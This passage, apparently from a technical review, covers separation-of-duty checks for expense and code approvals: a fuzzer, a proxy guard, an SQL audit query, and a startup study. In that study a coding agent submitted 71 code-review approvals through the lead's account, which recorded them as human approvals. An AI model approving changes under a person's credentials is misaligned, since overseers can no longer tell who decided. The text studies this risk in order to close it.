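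Writing the annotations takes some understanding of the application. Eleven people who were unfamiliar with Anota and the test programs annotated six programs, and their annotations caught the target flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the 11 failures concerned the only access-control flaw in the set. Wang and colleagues remark that this flaw is not an ideal target, because developers who know that a route needs protection can simply protect it. The same is true of self-approval, because the annotation contains the same comparison as the guard. The annotation is more useful when the guard is somewhere else, such as in middleware, because it then checks that the guard ran before the write.

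The fuzzer also has to produce a self-approval, by logging in as Alice, submitting a report and then approving it. In their tests of access control, Wang and colleagues gave the fuzzer an account with few privileges. In the expense service that would be Carol's, and the role check would stop her before she reached the annotation. Their fuzzer missed four known flaws, one of which required a similar sequence, in which one user invites another.

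Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, takes the opposite approach and leaves the application's code alone. BACGuard is a proxy that receives each request before the application does. It identifies the caller from the login token or session, works out who owns the requested item from the foreign keys in the database, and evaluates

permitted(principal, action, resource)

It blocks the request if the answer is no. A language model handles the cases that these facts don't settle, mainly responses that might leak another user's data.

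On a deliberately vulnerable application, BACGuard blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 legitimate requests. A conventional web application firewall, which looks for suspicious patterns in requests, blocked 40% of the attacks and 25% of the legitimate requests. BACGuard also blocked every attack on five other applications, three of them real products with published flaws. However, the 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times each, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Open Policy Agent made the same decisions on incoming requests when Ndebugre gave it the same facts, which suggests that the value comes from recovering those facts.

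The formula could express the no-self-approval rule, and the foreign key from `submitter_id` to the users table identifies who submitted each report. But the policy that BACGuard derives automatically would probably get the rule wrong. Like FLINT, BACGuard treats ownership as a reason to allow access, so on an approval route it might let Alice approve her own report and block Bob. If it classified the route by role instead, it would still let Alice approve the report because she is an approver. Someone would have to write the ban by hand, and Ndebugre did not test such a rule.

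When BACGuard runs without the language model, it also allows requests on routes it cannot classify, unless the operator chooses to refuse them. It checks only web requests, so it would miss a background job that the database constraint would stop.

### An audit query that should return no rows

An audit looks at the approvals that the service has already stored. This query covers both parts of the invariant:

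```sql
SELECT a.id AS approval_id, a.report_id, a.approver_id, r.submitter_id
FROM approvals a
LEFT JOIN reports r ON r.id = a.report_id
WHERE a.approver_id = r.submitter_id
   OR a.approver_id IS NULL
   OR r.submitter_id IS NULL

UNION ALL

SELECT NULL, r.id, NULL, r.submitter_id
FROM reports r
WHERE r.status = 'approved'
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM approvals a WHERE a.report_id = r.id);
```

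The top half of the query finds self-approvals and approvals with a missing ID. The `LEFT JOIN` keeps approvals whose report no longer exists, which an ordinary join would drop. The bottom half finds reports marked as approved that have no approval record, such as a report someone approved through the general edit route. If the company adopted the rule in its third year, both halves also need a start date.

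An audit query can return no rows even when self-approvals exist, for example because it runs on an empty copy of the database or compares employee numbers with user IDs. The audit should therefore report how many approvals it examined. The team can also test the query by inserting one self-approval into a test database without the constraint and checking that the query returns exactly that row.

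Constraints and run-time guards can block only writes made while they are enabled. An audit also finds self-approvals stored before the constraint existed or while enforcement was off. It can use facts that nobody had at the time of approval, which no constraint could have checked. For example, if the staff directory first shows in June that two accounts belong to the same person, a query that joins approvals to the directory will find every report that person has submitted from one account and approved from the other since January.

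Some patterns are suspicious only when seen across many approval records. The rules may allow Alice and Bob to approve each other's claims, but an auditor would want to know if neither ever uses another approver.

Like the constraint, the query checks only the current submitter, so it misses the report that Alice reassigned to Carol before approving it. A version that joins the list of past submitters finds that report, provided the service has kept the list. An audit may also run too late, after the company has paid the claim.

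### Recomputing approvals at a startup

Code review has the same rule and leaves similar records. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) audited 786 merged pull requests (GitHub's name for proposed code changes) at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, the startup's technical lead, directed many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. At least 229 of the pull requests carried an explicit sign of agent involvement, and Manji inferred agent involvement in another 428.

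The company's rule was that every change to the main branch needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the automated tests. GitHub can enforce this, but Manji did not rely on GitHub's enforcement. The audit recomputed the result for each merge from the stored records:

1. Find the final revision of the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, from another account, before the merge. Ignore approvals that GitHub dismissed or that the reviewer later replaced.
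3. Find the latest test run on that revision that started before the merge, and require it to have succeeded and finished before the merge.

The calculation needs about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for the whole set, so a team could run it on a schedule. Leaving out 63 automatic updates by a dependency bot, it gave these results:

| Period and destination | Merges | Merges that met both conditions |
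|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, before the rule applied to everyone | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

The recomputation confirmed that GitHub had enforced the rule wherever enforcement was active. It also found merges from periods when enforcement had lapsed, merges into branches that the rule did not cover, and a few merges that a tool had wrongly recorded as passing their tests. None of these would have been visible from the current settings alone.

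### Different accounts, but perhaps not two people

All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed the audit. Manji then compared the approvals with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, looking for the commands that had submitted them:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The technical lead's | 185 |
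| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| The technical lead's, through an agent session | An engineer's | 71 |

For 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent acting through the technical lead's account. In 57 of those, the change also showed signs of agent involvement. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary approval by the lead.

The 71 cases include some where Manji had decided and a session passed the approval on, and others where Manji left the decision to a session. Manji kept no record of which were which, and nobody can now reconstruct it. The other 192 merges are also uncertain. The engineers' transcripts were not available, and one engineer said that review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks their findings and decides.

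This is a limit of the invariant itself, even in the stricter form that compares people instead of accounts. All 71 merges would satisfy the stricter form, because the two accounts belong to different people. The comparison shows whose authority each action used, but separation of duty requires two people to have made decisions, and no field in the record identifies who decided. If Alice's agent submits her hotel bill and Bob's agent approves it through Bob's account, the guard, the Cedar proof, the constraint and the audit query all pass, even if Bob doesn't know about the bill.

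Manji proposes recording who made a decision separately from which account acted on it. Agents would have their own identities, only people would hold approval credentials, and each action would be linked to the session that performed it and the decision it relied on. An agent must not be able to write the decision record, or the record would prove nothing, so it should come through a channel that no agent can use.

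Even with separate identities, the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. One way to exclude them is to list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Manji would also bar agents from changing the enforcement settings and keep a history of every change to those settings.

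These are mostly untested proposals. When Manji finished the paper, agents were still acting through the lead's account, and no auditor had assessed the evidence. The study covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. The central finding is less affected by these weaknesses than most, because it depends on matching commands to platform records, and a hand check of 15 matched approvals confirmed them all.

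In the expense service, Bob could confirm each approval with a security key that his agent cannot operate. The service would store the confirmation with the report's version, and a foreign key from the approvals table could then block any approval that lacks a confirmation. The approval should also have a field for the agent session, left empty when Bob acts directly.

Finance would still have to define what a confirmation means, as Manji recommends for code review. One of the startup's engineers approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a related fault, but GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. If Bob wants to approve a claim "once the receipt arrives", the service should make him send it back instead.
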